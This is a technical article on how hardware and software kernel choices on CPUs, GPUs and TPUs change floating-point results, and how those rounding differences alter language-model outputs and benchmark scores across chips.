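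In a separate audit of NAVSIM, which Guo and colleagues discuss, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the simulation could go badly wrong when it used the pseudoinverse. In a test of 32 scenes, the median simulated path was 32 kilometres long, for a drive of a few seconds. This did not happen with the other two methods. Guo and colleagues saw nothing similar on Broadwell, where the longest human path was 66 metres. An error of that size would explain why so many labels changed on Sapphire Rapids, but Guo and colleagues did not show that the two problems have the same cause.

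### Which processors agreed

Guo and colleagues also regenerated 260 scenes on AMD Rome, and all nine columns matched the published labels in every scene. In a larger check of the lane-keeping column alone, Rome agreed with Broadwell on all 67,035 scenes. The AMD chip therefore matched Broadwell, an older Intel chip, even though Intel's newer Sapphire Rapids did not. Agreement here depended on the kernel rather than the chip's maker, unlike the speed penalty from MKL's vendor check.

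Rome and Broadwell gave different results in the image-classifier tests, so chips that agree in one program can differ in another. The two chips may also have differed slightly inside NAVSIM's simulator. Most of the labels are passes or fails, so a difference in the last digit of a car's position would change a label only if the car was almost exactly at the limit. The labels resemble a classifier's answers in that respect, and most changes of code path would probably not affect them.

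Guo and colleagues compared training labels but did not re-score competition entries on both kinds of processor, so it is unknown whether any team's place on the NAVSIM leaderboard would change. If the organisers score every entry on the same machine, a bad kernel would affect all of them, though perhaps not equally. The researchers also did not train a planner on the Sapphire Rapids labels, so the effect of those labels on a planner's driving is unknown too.

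The users' reports include benchmark scores. One user's overall score returned to a normal 0.96 after they changed machines. In 2025 another user got zero on one accelerator and a reasonable score on a different one, and a third user in that discussion, who had a Sapphire Rapids processor, reported the same problem. Fixing the random seeds and turning on deterministic algorithms made no difference. These reports suggest that whole scores can fail, but they are weak evidence about the CPU because the users either changed the CPU and the accelerator together or did not say which had changed.

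The faulty values in the study came from simulation code on a CPU, before any neural network had trained on them, and the study did not involve language models. A language model's evaluation could have the same problem if its test environment includes a physical simulation or other heavy numerical work, even when the model always runs on the same accelerator. Evaluations that only compare text with an answer key do very little numerical work outside the model.

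## How is code chosen on GPUs and other accelerators?

Most of a language model's arithmetic runs on an accelerator, where several pieces of software choose code in turn. On an NVIDIA GPU, the inference engine picks a routine for attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. For each matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's library picks a kernel to suit the GPU and the sizes of the matrices. Some systems use an autotuner instead, which times several kernels and keeps the fastest. The chip's matrix units then add the products in an order that NVIDIA doesn't document. Each choice of code, and the order of addition, can change the last digits of a result.

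### The attention routine

vLLM, an open-source inference engine, has a ranked list of attention routines for each group of NVIDIA GPUs. According to vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support*, the engine works down the list and takes the first routine that supports the chip, the model's dimensions and the number format. For models with standard attention, FlashAttention comes first on the A100 and H100. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, a different package called FlashInfer comes first.

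The same name can also refer to different code on different GPUs. By default, vLLM runs FlashAttention 2 on the A100, FlashAttention 3 on the H100 and FlashAttention 4 on Blackwell. FlashInfer also has separate kernels for different GPU generations.

The number format also affects the choice. In vLLM, neither FlashAttention nor FlashInfer accepts FP32, so someone who switches a model from BF16 to FP32 to reduce rounding errors also gets a different attention routine. The next routine on the list is written in Triton, a programming language for GPU kernels.

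Users can name a routine when they start vLLM. If the chip can't run it, vLLM stops with an error that includes the reason. MKL, by contrast, silently returns to its automatic choice when a processor lacks the requested code path.

Other engines have their own rules for choosing code. Wimbauer and colleagues built 30 working systems by combining four engines, six attention routines and three types of NVIDIA GPU. At temperature 0, they could identify the engine, the routine and the GPU from a model's replies alone.

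### Dividing up a matrix multiplication

A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which roughly correspond to a CPU's cores. The A100 has 108. To multiply two matrices, a kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to an SM, which computes the tile's dot products.

This works well when there are many tiles. But when a model generates text, the output has only one row for each request in progress. With 32 requests and a layer that produces 4,096 numbers for each, the output needs only 32 tiles of 32 by 128, so at least 76 of the A100's SMs are idle.

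Many kernels solve this with a method called split-K, where K is the length of the dot products. The kernel cuts each dot product into segments, gives the segments to different SMs and adds up the subtotals. With eight segments per dot product, the 32 tiles become 256 pieces of work. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, split-K made five of six typical text-generation multiplications 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast. The sixth, the model's last layer, already has plenty of tiles because it produces a score for each of 128,256 tokens.

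Splitting a sum into segments changes how its terms are grouped. Cooper and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 segments, and each number gave a different output on all six multiplications. Outputs can therefore differ between chips when the software chooses the number of segments to keep all the SMs busy. Because the cards have different numbers of SMs, one common rule split the same multiplication into 2 segments on the A100 (108 SMs), 8 on the L40S (142 SMs) and 16 on the H100 (114 SMs). Under that rule, four of the six multiplications gave different results on different GPUs.

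The kernel also needs a method for combining the subtotals. One method is atomic addition, in which each SM adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware prevents these additions from interfering with each other but does not control their order. When Cooper and colleagues ran each multiplication 50 times with atomic addition, they got 50 different results in 15 of the 18 combinations of multiplication and GPU. Adding the subtotals in a fixed order gave the same result every time and was about 4% faster in the median case.

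### How NVIDIA's library picks a kernel

The manual for NVIDIA's implementation of BLAS, *cuBLAS* (2026), explains that the library uses rules, called heuristics, to predict which kernel will be fastest based on the matrix sizes, the GPU's configuration and other parameters. In a blog post, NVIDIA adds that the software behind these heuristics detects details such as the GPU's clock speeds and whether its owner has partitioned it. NVIDIA documents these inputs but not the rules.

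A CPU library typically checks the processor once, but cuBLAS chooses a kernel for each matrix size. The number of requests in progress sets one of the matrix's dimensions, so a request can get a different kernel when the server is busier. Cooper and colleagues computed the same request's row at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. On every GPU and for every multiplication, the cuBLAS results at all eleven larger batch sizes differed from the result at batch size 1.

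Users have limited control over the choice. On older GPUs, programmers could select one of 24 numbered algorithms, but NVIDIA states that this setting has no effect on the A100's generation or later. A newer interface, cuBLASLt, returns a list of candidate kernels that programmers can time and choose from. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication did not give users this choice when NVIDIA described it in a blog post.

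In the cuBLAS manual, NVIDIA promises identical bits on every run if the library version, the GPU architecture and the number of SMs are all the same. The promise therefore doesn't cover a new version of cuBLAS on the same card, or two versions of one GPU with different numbers of SMs. It also doesn't hold when a program runs several GPU streams at once, unless the programmer takes extra steps. cuBLAS adds the subtotals from split-K in a fixed order, and only a few of its other routines can use atomic additions, if the programmer allows them. Elsewhere in its documentation, NVIDIA warns that the same function with the same inputs may give different bits on different architectures.

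### The same multiplications on three GPUs

Cooper and colleagues used cuBLAS in their FP32 test, where none of seven multiplications gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. They generated the inputs on a CPU so that all three GPUs started with the same bits, and they installed the same software versions on each machine.

The A100 and L40S disagreed on every multiplication. The H100 matched the A100 on three and the L40S on two, and all three GPUs gave different results on the other two. Cooper and colleagues attribute the five matches to luck, because cuBLAS happened to choose the same kernel on both GPUs in each case.

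These multiplications ran on the GPUs' ordinary FP32 units, which follow IEEE 754, so the chips' basic arithmetic was the same. When the researchers ran the seven multiplications with their own kernels, which add in the same order on every GPU, all three chips gave identical bits. This is strong evidence that the differences came from the kernels cuBLAS had chosen.

### Autotuning

cuBLAS normally predicts which kernel will be fastest, whereas an autotuner measures it. The autotuner runs each candidate on the local GPU and keeps the winner for later use. Triton includes one, and cuBLAS has an experimental version.

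Cooper and colleagues gave the same autotuner 72 candidates, which combined 18 tile configurations with four possible numbers of segments, and ran it on nine multiplications. The autotuner chose the same candidate on all three GPUs for only three of the nine. When they repeated the search on the A100, its choice changed for one multiplication, because two candidates were almost equally fast and small timing variations decided between them.

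The autotuner often chose different candidates on different GPUs without changing the result. For a text-generation multiplication, the 72 candidates produced only four distinct outputs, because tile height and width did not affect the order of addition in these kernels. Seven of the nine multiplications gave the same bits on all three GPUs, even though the autotuner had chosen different candidates for four of those seven. The other two were the only ones for which it had chosen different numbers of segments. It chose 8, 4 and 8 segments on the A100, L40S and H100 for one, and 2, 2 and 1 for the other.

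An ordinary autotuner would probably cause more differences than this, because Cooper and colleagues had ruled out atomic additions and the faster but less precise TF32 arithmetic. When they allowed TF32, the autotuner chose it in 26 of 27 cases.

Autotuning can also make a program's results depend on when someone compiled it. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. For each random seed, the model produces five candidate structures and ranks them. The program uses XLA, a compiler that can time candidate kernels on GPUs while it compiles. Compiling the same program again changed the top-ranked structure in 7.3% of predictions on an NVIDIA L4 and in none on two generations of Google's TPUs. XLA's timing step is a likely reason for the changes on the GPU, and users can avoid that step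 by setting a flag for deterministic operations.

### TF32 and the matrix units

Tensor cores, NVIDIA's matrix units, are much faster than the ordinary FP32 units, but they can't use FP32 inputs at full precision. TF32 is a compromise in which the tensor core rounds each FP32 input to an 11-bit significand, about 3 decimal digits, but keeps FP32's range. A program can therefore store all its numbers in FP32 and still multiply them with little more precision than BF16.

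Cooper and colleagues measured the effect on nine multiplications. With TF32, the error reached about 760 millionths of the output's scale, compared with 5 millionths for true FP32. The median text-generation multiplication ran 2.4 times as fast with TF32, and the median prompt-processing multiplication ran 5.6 times as fast.

The test used the same kernel with the same order of work on every GPU, so it also shows what the matrix units contribute. The A100 and L40S gave the same results on all nine multiplications, and the H100 differed from both on all nine. The A100 and L40S use the same TF32 instruction, while the H100 uses a different one. With cuBLAS in FP32, however, the A100 and L40S never gave the same results.

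Programmers can easily use TF32 without knowing it. In cuBLAS, a program has to turn it on for FP32 data, but Triton uses it by default. Cooper and colleagues switched TF32 off in PyTorch and then ran Triton kernels that did not specify a precision. On all three GPUs, all nine results were identical to the TF32 ones. PyTorch's switch does not affect Triton's kernels, so the programmer has to set the precision for each multiplication inside them. The environment variable `NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE` turns TF32 off across NVIDIA's own libraries.

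On Blackwell GPUs, cuBLAS offers another way to do FP32 multiplication on tensor cores. An FP32 number can be written exactly as the sum of three BF16 numbers with different scales:

a = a₀ + 2⁻⁸a₁ + 2⁻¹⁶a₂

Multiplying two such numbers takes nine BF16 products, which the tensor cores compute and add together. NVIDIA describes the method as at least as accurate as ordinary FP32 but notes that the results don't comply with IEEE 754. Users have to turn the method on, and if they do, "FP32" on a Blackwell GPU will use different arithmetic from FP32 on an H100.

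### Kernels for 8-bit models

Many models run with their weights compressed to 8-bit integers. Sums of integers are exact in any order, but this does not guarantee that a model's results are unaffected by the choice of kernel.

Chen tested this on a single RTX 4090 GPU. vLLM has two kernels for 8-bit integer multiplication, one based on NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and one written in Triton. Chen switched between them with an environment variable and changed nothing else. Each kernel produced the same text after a restart, but the two kernels' outputs differed from each other for all 64 prompts in the largest test.

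The difference arises after the sum, when the kernel converts the integer total back into an ordinary number. It multiplies the total by two scale factors, one for the weights (s_w) and one for the layer's inputs (s_a), and rounds the result to BF16. One kernel can compute (total × s_a) × s_w and another total × (s_a × s_w). These are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently. When Chen gave both kernels the same inputs, their outputs never differed by more than one BF16 step.

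Chen then replaced the weights' scale factors with powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it normally causes no rounding. With this change, the two kernels agreed exactly in all 196 layers of one model and all 252 of another, which confirms that the scale factors had caused the earlier differences.

The same test with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) gave larger differences between kernels. FP8 sums are not exact, and the differences grew with the length of the dot products.

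According to Chen, engines typically choose among such kernels when they load the model, based on hardware checks, environment variables and heuristics. The engines record the choice only in a detailed debugging log. Readers of a benchmark table usually cannot find out which kernel ran.

### Chips from other makers

Moving a model to another maker's chip replaces most of this software. NVIDIA's GPUs use the CUDA platform, which includes cuBLAS. AMD's GPUs use ROCm, which has its own matrix libraries. Google's TPUs run programs compiled with XLA, and Amazon's Trainium chips use the Neuron compiler and libraries.

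vLLM runs on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs but selects attention routines differently on each. On AMD GPUs, the default is a Triton routine whose source code also runs on NVIDIA and Intel GPUs, as vLLM explains in a blog post. Sharing source code does not guarantee the same bits, because Triton compiles it separately for each chip. Cooper and colleagues' TF32 test had already shown one Triton kernel giving different results on two NVIDIA GPUs.

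AMD also provides a set of faster kernels called AITER, which users can turn on with one environment variable (AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization*). One of the AITER attention routines sends requests to different specialised kernels, according to vLLM's *Beyond Porting*. An older AMD routine uses one kernel to process the prompt and another to generate text, but falls back to a slower kernel if the second doesn't support the model's dimensions. The description "the same model in vLLM on an AMD GPU" can therefore refer to several combinations of code.

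The default precision also varies between kinds of chip. If an XLA program multiplies FP32 matrices without specifying a precision, the compiler picks one. Pazienza lists the defaults:

| Chip | Default for FP32 matrix products | Bits in the significand |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | BF16 | 8 |
| NVIDIA GPU | TF32 | 11 |
| CPU | FP32 | 24 |

A program can request the highest precision instead. GPUs then use true FP32, while TPUs compute each product with six BF16 multiplications. TPUs presumably split each input into three parts, as cuBLAS does on Blackwell, and skip the three smallest of the nine resulting products.

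Chips can disagree even when their settings match. Pazienza ran 300 protein structure predictions on two TPU generations, the v5e and v6e, with the same compiler version and precision settings, and the top-ranked structure differed in 18% of them. XLA generates different code for each TPU generation and does not fix the order of additions. When Pazienza ran the main part of the network in FP32 and requested the highest precision for matrix products, both TPUs and three NVIDIA GPUs agreed on nearly every prediction. Neither change alone was enough to make the v6e and NVIDIA's L4 agree this closely.

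With FP8, even the stored numbers can differ between chips. According to AMD's *Data types and precision support*, the MI300 series supports a version called FNUZ in hardware, which differs from the FP8 format on NVIDIA's H100. AMD's newer MI350 series instead supports the version from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group.

FNUZ has no infinities and no negative zero. AMD's *FP8 Numbers* explains that FNUZ uses the bit pattern that would otherwise mean negative zero, a 1 followed by seven 0s, for "not a number", the marker for an invalid result. This frees other bit patterns and gives the format one more exponent value. Software has to convert FP8 weights between the two versions because the same eight bits don't always represent the same number. This applies between AMD's MI300 and MI350 series as well as between AMD and NVIDIA.

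### Comparison with CPU dispatch

Accelerator software, like CPU dispatch, detects the chip and picks code for it, often without the user's knowledge. But MKL runs on both Intel's and AMD's processors and treats them differently, whereas accelerator makers each supply their own library. Nvidia's cuBLAS doesn't run on AMD's GPUs, so it can't contain a slow path for them, and Fog's complaint about MKL has no direct equivalent.

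An inference engine such as vLLM is more like MKL, because it runs on several makers' chips and may have better-tuned code for some than for others. Unlike MKL, vLLM is open source and its ranked lists are public.

Separate libraries also make it harder to get matching results. MKL's `COMPATIBLE` setting runs the same code on Intel and AMD processors, but cuBLAS has no such setting for AMD's GPUs. Existing GPU options each cover only one maker's products. NVIDIA offers a way to compute identical sums on different NVIDIA GPUs, and Intel's *Floating Point Conditional Numerical Reproducibility on CPU and GPU* extends part of MKL's reproducibility mode to Intel's GPUs. Cooper and colleagues expect their fixed-order method to work on any chip with correct IEEE 754 arithmetic, but they tested it only on NVIDIA's chips and describe getting bit-identical results across makers as an open problem.

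| What is chosen | Who or what chooses | Information used | Documented? | Can users fix the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU code path | Numerical library, such as MKL | Processor's maker, model and features | Partly: Intel doesn't specify the path for AMD chips | Yes, but MKL offers fewer options on AMD chips |
| Attention routine | Inference engine, such as vLLM | GPU generation, model dimensions, number format | Yes, in ranked lists | Yes, when starting the engine |
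| Matrix kernel | Chip maker's library, such as cuBLAS | Matrix sizes and GPU configuration | Inputs yes, rules no | Partly, through cuBLASLt |
| Autotuned kernel | Autotuner in Triton or XLA | Measured speed on the local chip | The method is, but the winner can vary | Yes, by setting one configuration or turning autotuning off |
| Order of addition in a matrix unit | Chip's designers | Fixed in the hardware for each instruction | Not by NVIDIA | No, but programs can avoid the matrix units at a cost in speed |

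## How does a rounding difference change a model's answer?

Most rounding differences between chips do not change the text. Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the next token only if it changes which token has the highest logit, and at most steps one token's logit is far above the rest. But an answer can contain hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a single changed token can alter everything after it.

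### When the top token changes

The decision margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits at one step, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). A token whose logit is x nats higher than another's is eˣ times as probable, so a lead of 0.1 nats makes it about 1.1 times as probable and a lead of 5 nats about 150 times.

Yuan and colleagues describe a close case in which two BF16 runs answered the same question differently. Where the answers first differed, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a margin of about 0.125 nats. In the other run, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding had moved the two logits relative to each other by slightly more than 0.125 nats, just enough to change the token.

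Only relative movement matters, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Suppose token a leads on one system, z(v) is the logit of token v there, and Δz(v) is the change in that logit on a second system. Leaving aside exact ties, the second system picks a different token if and only if some token v satisfies

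Δz(v) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(v).

Rounding changes which token ranks first only if it raises another token's score, relative to the leading token's, by more than the original gap between them. That other token is usually the runner-up, but a token in third place can also win if rounding favours it enough.

Du and colleagues also looked at what distinguishes the steps where the token changes. They ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 school maths problems in BF16 and again in FP16, a 16-bit format with an 11-bit significand. Both runs used the same GPU, so the test changed the number format but not the chip. The texts differed on 59 problems. The model's accumulated rounding error was no larger for those 59 than for the other 41, but the margins were much smaller, averaging about 0.04 nats where the texts first diverged, compared with 5.7 nats at comparable steps in the other 41. In 30 of the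 59 cases the margin was exactly zero because the two best logits were the same BF16 number.

Mixture-of-experts models also make close decisions before they reach the logits. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) points out that a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, which can shift the logits much more than rounding alone would.

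### How often answers diverge

Cooper and colleagues turned the comparison of margin and shift into an estimate. If g is the margin at one step and Δ is the amount by which a different GPU changes it, the chance p that the token changes is

p = ½ × E[P(g < |Δ|)].

Here P(g < |Δ|) is the chance that the margin is smaller than the shift, and E takes the average over all the shifts that occur. The factor of ½ reflects the fact that a shift can widen the leader's lead as well as narrow it. An answer of L tokens stays the same only if none of its tokens changes, so the chance that it diverges is

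1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

The researchers recorded margins at 2.6 million steps from three small models to put numbers into the formula. Median margins were between 4 and 19 nats, but about 1% of steps had a margin below 0.1 nats. For small x, the share of steps with a margin below x was roughly proportional to x, with a constant of 0.06 to 0.17 per nat.

Suppose the value is 0.1 per nat and the answer is 500 tokens long. In BF16, the median shift between GPUs was 0.063 nats. The chance of a margin smaller than that is 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.0063, so p is about 0.003 and the answer has about a 79% chance of diverging. In FP32, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018 nats, which lowers the chance of divergence to about 0.045%. A 5,000-token answer would almost certainly diverge in BF16 but would have less than a 0.5% chance of diverging in FP32.

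Using the median shift is a simplification. When the share of small margins grows in proportion to x, p depends on the average shift, which a few large shifts can pull well above the median. The formula also assumes that margins and shifts are independent. It still works fairly well. Cooper and colleagues compared its predictions with measured divergence rates ranging from 0.08% to 100%, and the predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

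The formula also implies that extra precision makes changed tokens rarer but can't rule them out, which would require identical logits. Making the shifts ten times smaller makes changed tokens ten times rarer.

The researchers ran the three models under greedy decoding on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with the same software. They used problems from school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH500 and AIME'24) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). The table shows the share of problems for which at least two of the GPUs produced different text in BF16, with the average position of the first differing token in brackets.

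| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89% (104) | 93% (189) | 100% (208) | 100% (145) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67% (65) | 80% (106) | 87% (153) | 31% (114) |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% (99) | 84% (204) | 100% (204) | 99% (131) |

The DeepSeek model, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, diverged at least as often as the others on every benchmark. One likely reason is the length of those chains. Another, which Yuan and colleagues found, is that the top two tokens in reasoning models often have very close probabilities.

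The standard prompt template for the Llama model includes the current date, so runs on different days start from different text. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, this alone made outputs appear to differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems, until they used the same date for every run.

They then repeated the experiment with a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in BF16 but computes in FP32. At most 0.51% of problems diverged in any of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and none diverged in seven of them. Yuan and colleagues had seen a similar contrast when they varied the GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, over 90% of MATH500 problems diverged in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32.

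With Cooper and colleagues' own fixed-order kernels, only one problem still diverged, and they traced the divergence to a single token. Their kernels did not cover attention, and in the model's first layer the H100's attention results differed from the other GPUs' by about 0.00000006. The difference grew through the later layers. On the A100 and L40S, one token led by 0.0000038 nats, but on the H100 the top two tokens were exactly tied, and the software's tie-breaking rule chose the other one. This was the only such change in 381,426 tokens, and the final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

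### After the first different token

A model computes each token from all the text before it. Once two runs differ by one token, they are working from different inputs and can diverge further without any more rounding differences.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers diverge. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again under a realistic load, with the server processing several at once. Typically, the first few hundred tokens of an answer were identical in both runs, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, though, most answers had almost no consecutive matching tokens. That probably overstates how much the meaning changed, because one extra word shifts the position of every later word.

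### Different answers from one machine

The requests in that experiment diverged without any change of chip. Thinking Machines showed the same effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

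The kernels that generate a language model's text normally don't use atomic additions, whose order on a GPU varies from run to run. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the common explanation that these additions make a language model's outputs vary. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns identical outputs.

But users don't control the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is and can change the last digits of their logits. So the same question can get different answers at different times of day, even though every kernel is deterministic. Thinking Machines notes that this also applies to servers that use CPUs or TPUs.

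These kernels lack batch invariance, which Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) define formally in *God Does Not Play Dice*. A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for a given request has the same bits regardless of the batch's size, the other requests in it and the request's position.

One attention kernel violates batch invariance because it uses the batch size to decide how many pieces to split each request's work into. For long texts, it uses 9 pieces when the batch contains 8 requests and 3 pieces when it contains 32. AI agents now write many kernels like this. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published ones for which batch size matters and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. Developers can easily miss the problem because the usual tests only check that a kernel is fast and that its output is close enough to a reference.

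Most common kernels meet part of the definition. According to Gond and colleagues, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication gives a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Other users therefore usually affect a result only through how much work they give the server, not through what they write. Mixture-of-experts models can be an exception. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that limits on each expert's capacity can make which experts process a request depend on the other tokens in the batch.

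The engine can also change the order of addition by how it divides a single request. Suppose an attention kernel processes a 128-token text in blocks of 32 tokens. If it processes the whole text at once, it needs four blocks. If the engine has already stored results for the first 80 tokens, some kernels handle the stored and new parts separately, using three blocks for the 80 and two for the remaining 48. The sum then has five parts instead of four. For this reason, *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to cover the engine's scheduling and stored results as well as its kernels.

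With batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt, though inference was slower. A different GPU may still give a different answer.

Batch effects make it harder to tell how much of a difference comes from the chip. Two services that use different GPUs may answer the same prompts differently only because one service was busier. Cooper and colleagues measured this background variation by repeating their BF16 runs on the same GPU with different random seeds, which greedy decoding ignores. Between 6% and 25% of the pairs of runs differed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and none differed in the other two.

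Those percentages are not directly comparable with the 31 to 100% across GPUs, which counts a problem as divergent if any of three pairs of GPUs disagreed under any of three seeds. Each problem therefore had nine chances to diverge. But changing the GPU affected the logits much more than rerunning on the same one. Between runs on the same GPU, the margins were identical to the last bit at 95 to 99% of steps, whereas between GPUs the median margin moved by 0.063 nats. In the two combinations where runs on the same GPU did not vary, every problem diverged across GPUs.

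### Sampling

Rounding differences can also change answers produced by random sampling. Many engines, including vLLM, add a random number to each temperature-scaled logit and take the token with the highest total. With the same seed, two machines add the same random numbers, so they choose different tokens only when hardware shifts the totals by more than the gap between the top two. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when a second system recomputed them with the same seed. The second system used the first one's text at every step, so an early difference could not affect later tokens. In ordinary use, each system continues from its own text, and even a mismatch rate of 0.3% per token would make most 500-token answers diverge.

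Runs with different seeds produce different texts anyway, so a test of whether the hardware matters has to compare probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside varying sets of other requests. The logits varied by similar amounts at all steps, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 20% and 80%, because of how software converts logits into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention, a shift of 0.063 nats in the difference between their logits moves a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.06 points.

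The variation was about the same on three NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910, so the four chips are about equally sensitive to batching, but a model may still give different answers on different chips. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how susceptible a model is to this variation, because the model's probabilities show how many close decisions it made.

### Different text, same answer

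Two different texts can still give the same answer. For example, "Feynman was born in Queens" and "Feynman was born in New York City" are both true, because Queens is part of New York City.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's full text and its final answer stayed the same across repeated runs. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same 250 logic puzzles ten times at temperature 0. All ten runs produced identical text for 36.8% of the puzzles, but the same final answer for 99.6%. On college maths questions, the text never matched across all ten runs, and the final answer matched for only half of the questions. The researchers could not establish the cause because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. Longer outputs were less stable, as the formula for divergence would predict.

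Du and colleagues found a similar contrast when they switched between BF16 and FP16. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text in both formats for only 26.2% of a set of programming problems, yet the programs' test results agreed on 97.6%. On 100 maths problems, however, 19 of the model's answers flipped between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so accuracy barely changed, from 27% to 28%.

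For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the maths problems, only 2% of answers flipped. The prompt format was also different, so this is weak evidence that better models are more stable. That would make sense, though, because a model that can reliably solve a problem will often reach the same answer even when its reasoning steps change.

A changed token matters most when it is the answer itself, such as "Yes", "No" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. If the model replies with only that token, rounding could change only one choice. With the BF16 figures above, the chance of a change would be about 0.3%, but there would be no later text where the model could still reach the original answer.

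## How far do benchmark scores move between chips?

On benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, moving a language model to another chip usually changes its score by a percentage point or less. Larger changes come mostly from small benchmarks, where one question is worth several points, or from software that changed along with the chip.

### Nine points on a 30-question test

Yuan and colleagues reported one of the largest effects, "up to 9% variation in accuracy" for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under greedy decoding in BF16. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and programming benchmarks. Each model ran in 12 setups, which varied the GPU type (A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32).

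That figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. Even among the six A100 setups, the model's score ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. In FP32, all 12 setups produced the same text and scored 43.3%, which confirms that rounding caused the variation.

The benchmark was AIME'24, which has 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so scores on the A100 ranged from 11 to 16 correct answers. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, even though almost all of its outputs differed between setups. The other three models had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.6 points on AIME'24.

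A score from 30 problems is imprecise on any hardware. If a model can solve a share p of all problems of some kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 30 problems and a 50% chance of solving each, the standard error of a score is 9.1 points. A single run on AIME'24 therefore can't reliably distinguish a model that solves 45% of such problems from one that solves 55%.

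This error comes from the choice of problems, which is the same for both chips in a comparison. But the formula also gives how much scores would vary between runs if every answer were an independent coin toss. Real scores vary less, because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. A standard deviation of 9.15 points is therefore surprisingly high, though it may be partly due to chance, since 12 runs give only a rough estimate. The standard deviation was 5.4 points among the A100 setups and 11.8 among the L40S setups.

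These standard deviations also show how much the GPU type contributed. Subtracting the variation within each type from the total variation leaves a gap of about 5 points, or one and a half problems, between the average scores on the A100 and the L40S. Runs on the same GPU type often differed by more than that, so the experiment is weak evidence that GPU type affects the score. On MATH500, the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.3 points.

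The DeepSeek model's answers also varied in length. For a typical AIME'24 problem, the standard deviation across setups was about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning. Greedy decoding can make the DeepSeek model repeat itself, as Pape, Evertz and Schönherr note in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026). A run stuck in a loop can reach the 32,768-token limit without giving an answer, so one changed token could affect both the length and the score.

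That may be why the model did better with sampling. At temperature 0.7, with 16 runs per problem, its average score ranged from 53.1% to 56.9% across the six A100 setups, compared with an average of about 46% under greedy decoding. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to 54.2% to 55.2%, so averaging had reduced a spread of almost 17 points to one point.

### NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips

Yuan and colleagues used only NVIDIA GPUs. The largest comparison across chip makers is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which covers 35 open models on NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3, though not every model ran on every chip.

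The models answered questions about documents that Roig's software had generated from templates and a database of invented facts. The software could grade the replies against the database, without a judge model. Some questions were about things the documents did not contain, so any specific answer to them was fabricated. Each model ran eight times at each temperature.

Seven models ran on both the H200 and the MI300X at temperature 0, with about 32,000 tokens of documents:

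| Model | Accuracy, H200 | Accuracy, MI300X | Fabrication, H200 | Fabrication, MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.01% | 97.40% | 1.59% | 1.88% |
| GLM 4.6 | 92.81% | 93.26% | 8.68% | 7.04% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.15% | 91.24% | 5.70% | 3.37% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 89.80% | 90.54% | 14.93% | 13.00% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.26% | 90.20% | 22.82% | 20.24% |
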